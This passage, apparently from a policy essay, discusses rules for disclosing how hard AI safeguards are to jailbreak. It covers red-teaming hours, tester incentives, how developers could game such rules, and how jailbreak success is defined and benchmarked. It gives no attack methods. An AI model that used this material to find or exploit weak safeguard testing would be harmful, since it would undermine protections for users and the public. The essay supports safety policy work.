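A state safe harbour couldn't bind the European Commission, block a federal securities claim, or stop customers from leaving.

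### Whether developers would test less in order to know less

A duty to report known limits gives developers a reason not to look for them. Suppose a skilled tester needs 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the chance of finding one is the same in every hour of testing. A developer that tests for 20 hours has an 18% chance of finding a jailbreak, while one that tests for 200 hours has an 86% chance, so the more careful developer is nearly five times as likely to have an embarrassing result to report.

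Publishing the number of hours spent on testing helps, because "no breaks in 20 hours" is a weak claim. This may not be enough if customers don't know how much testing is reasonable, so the rule should also set a minimum.

New York came close to requiring developers to state known limits. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to test, before deploying a model, whether it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced that version, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports. The earlier duty did not specify how much risk was unreasonable, and it concerned the model as a whole, not the effort needed to break its safeguards.

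A minimum requirement for safeguards could have two parts. Developers would first run a published set of known attacks against their safeguards. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues tested the four models against, is a possible starting point because it covers attacks that defences already in use can block. Developers would then pay outside testers to attack the safeguards for a fixed number of hours, using any method and adapting as they went.

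If a rule counted only red-teaming hours, a developer could easily game it by hiring beginners. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers to be more competent on average than the attackers they stand in for, with competitive resources and good incentives. A rule could require developers to pay testers a bonus for each jailbreak they find, since testers paid only by the hour have little reason to find one that would delay a launch.

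Developers may treat any minimum as the most they need to do. The regulator would have to raise it as attacks improve, and could also require extra hours of testing if a developer's testers find a break near the end, since a late find suggests that more remain.

### Whether anyone could compare the numbers

Two honest developers can report very different figures about equally good filters, because they define a successful attack differently. Alder's jailbreak works on questions across most of the domain, but on only one attempt in five, so Alder could report that it had found no universal jailbreaks by the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues used. A developer that allowed its testers ten tries per question would count the same attack as a success across almost all of the domain.

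The hours are also uncertain, because participants in the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported their own development time. The query count included only users whose requests the filter had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the programme for something else. This is reasonable, but a developer that counted everyone would report more queries for the same effort.

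A regulator can fix some of this by defining what counts as a success, how many tries a tester gets, and whose hours count. The model clause already sets the threshold for success at half the help that the unprotected model gives.

Independent testers can provide the rest by attacking every model under the same conditions, as Timm and colleagues did. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. An earlier version measured both by sending a system plain harmful requests and then the same requests altered with known jailbreak techniques. The difference measures the attack's effect, and measuring ordinary safety separately keeps a model that already answers many harmful requests from looking robust merely because jailbreaks add little. The benchmark keeps its underlying evidence for controlled review instead of publishing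 it all.

A shared test still can't replace the developer's own report, because a standard set of attacks might never find the weakness that Alder's contractor spent 40 hours looking for in one filter. Even if readers can't compare those 40 hours with Birch's figure, they can compare them with the figure in Alder's next report, and ask why if it has fallen to four.
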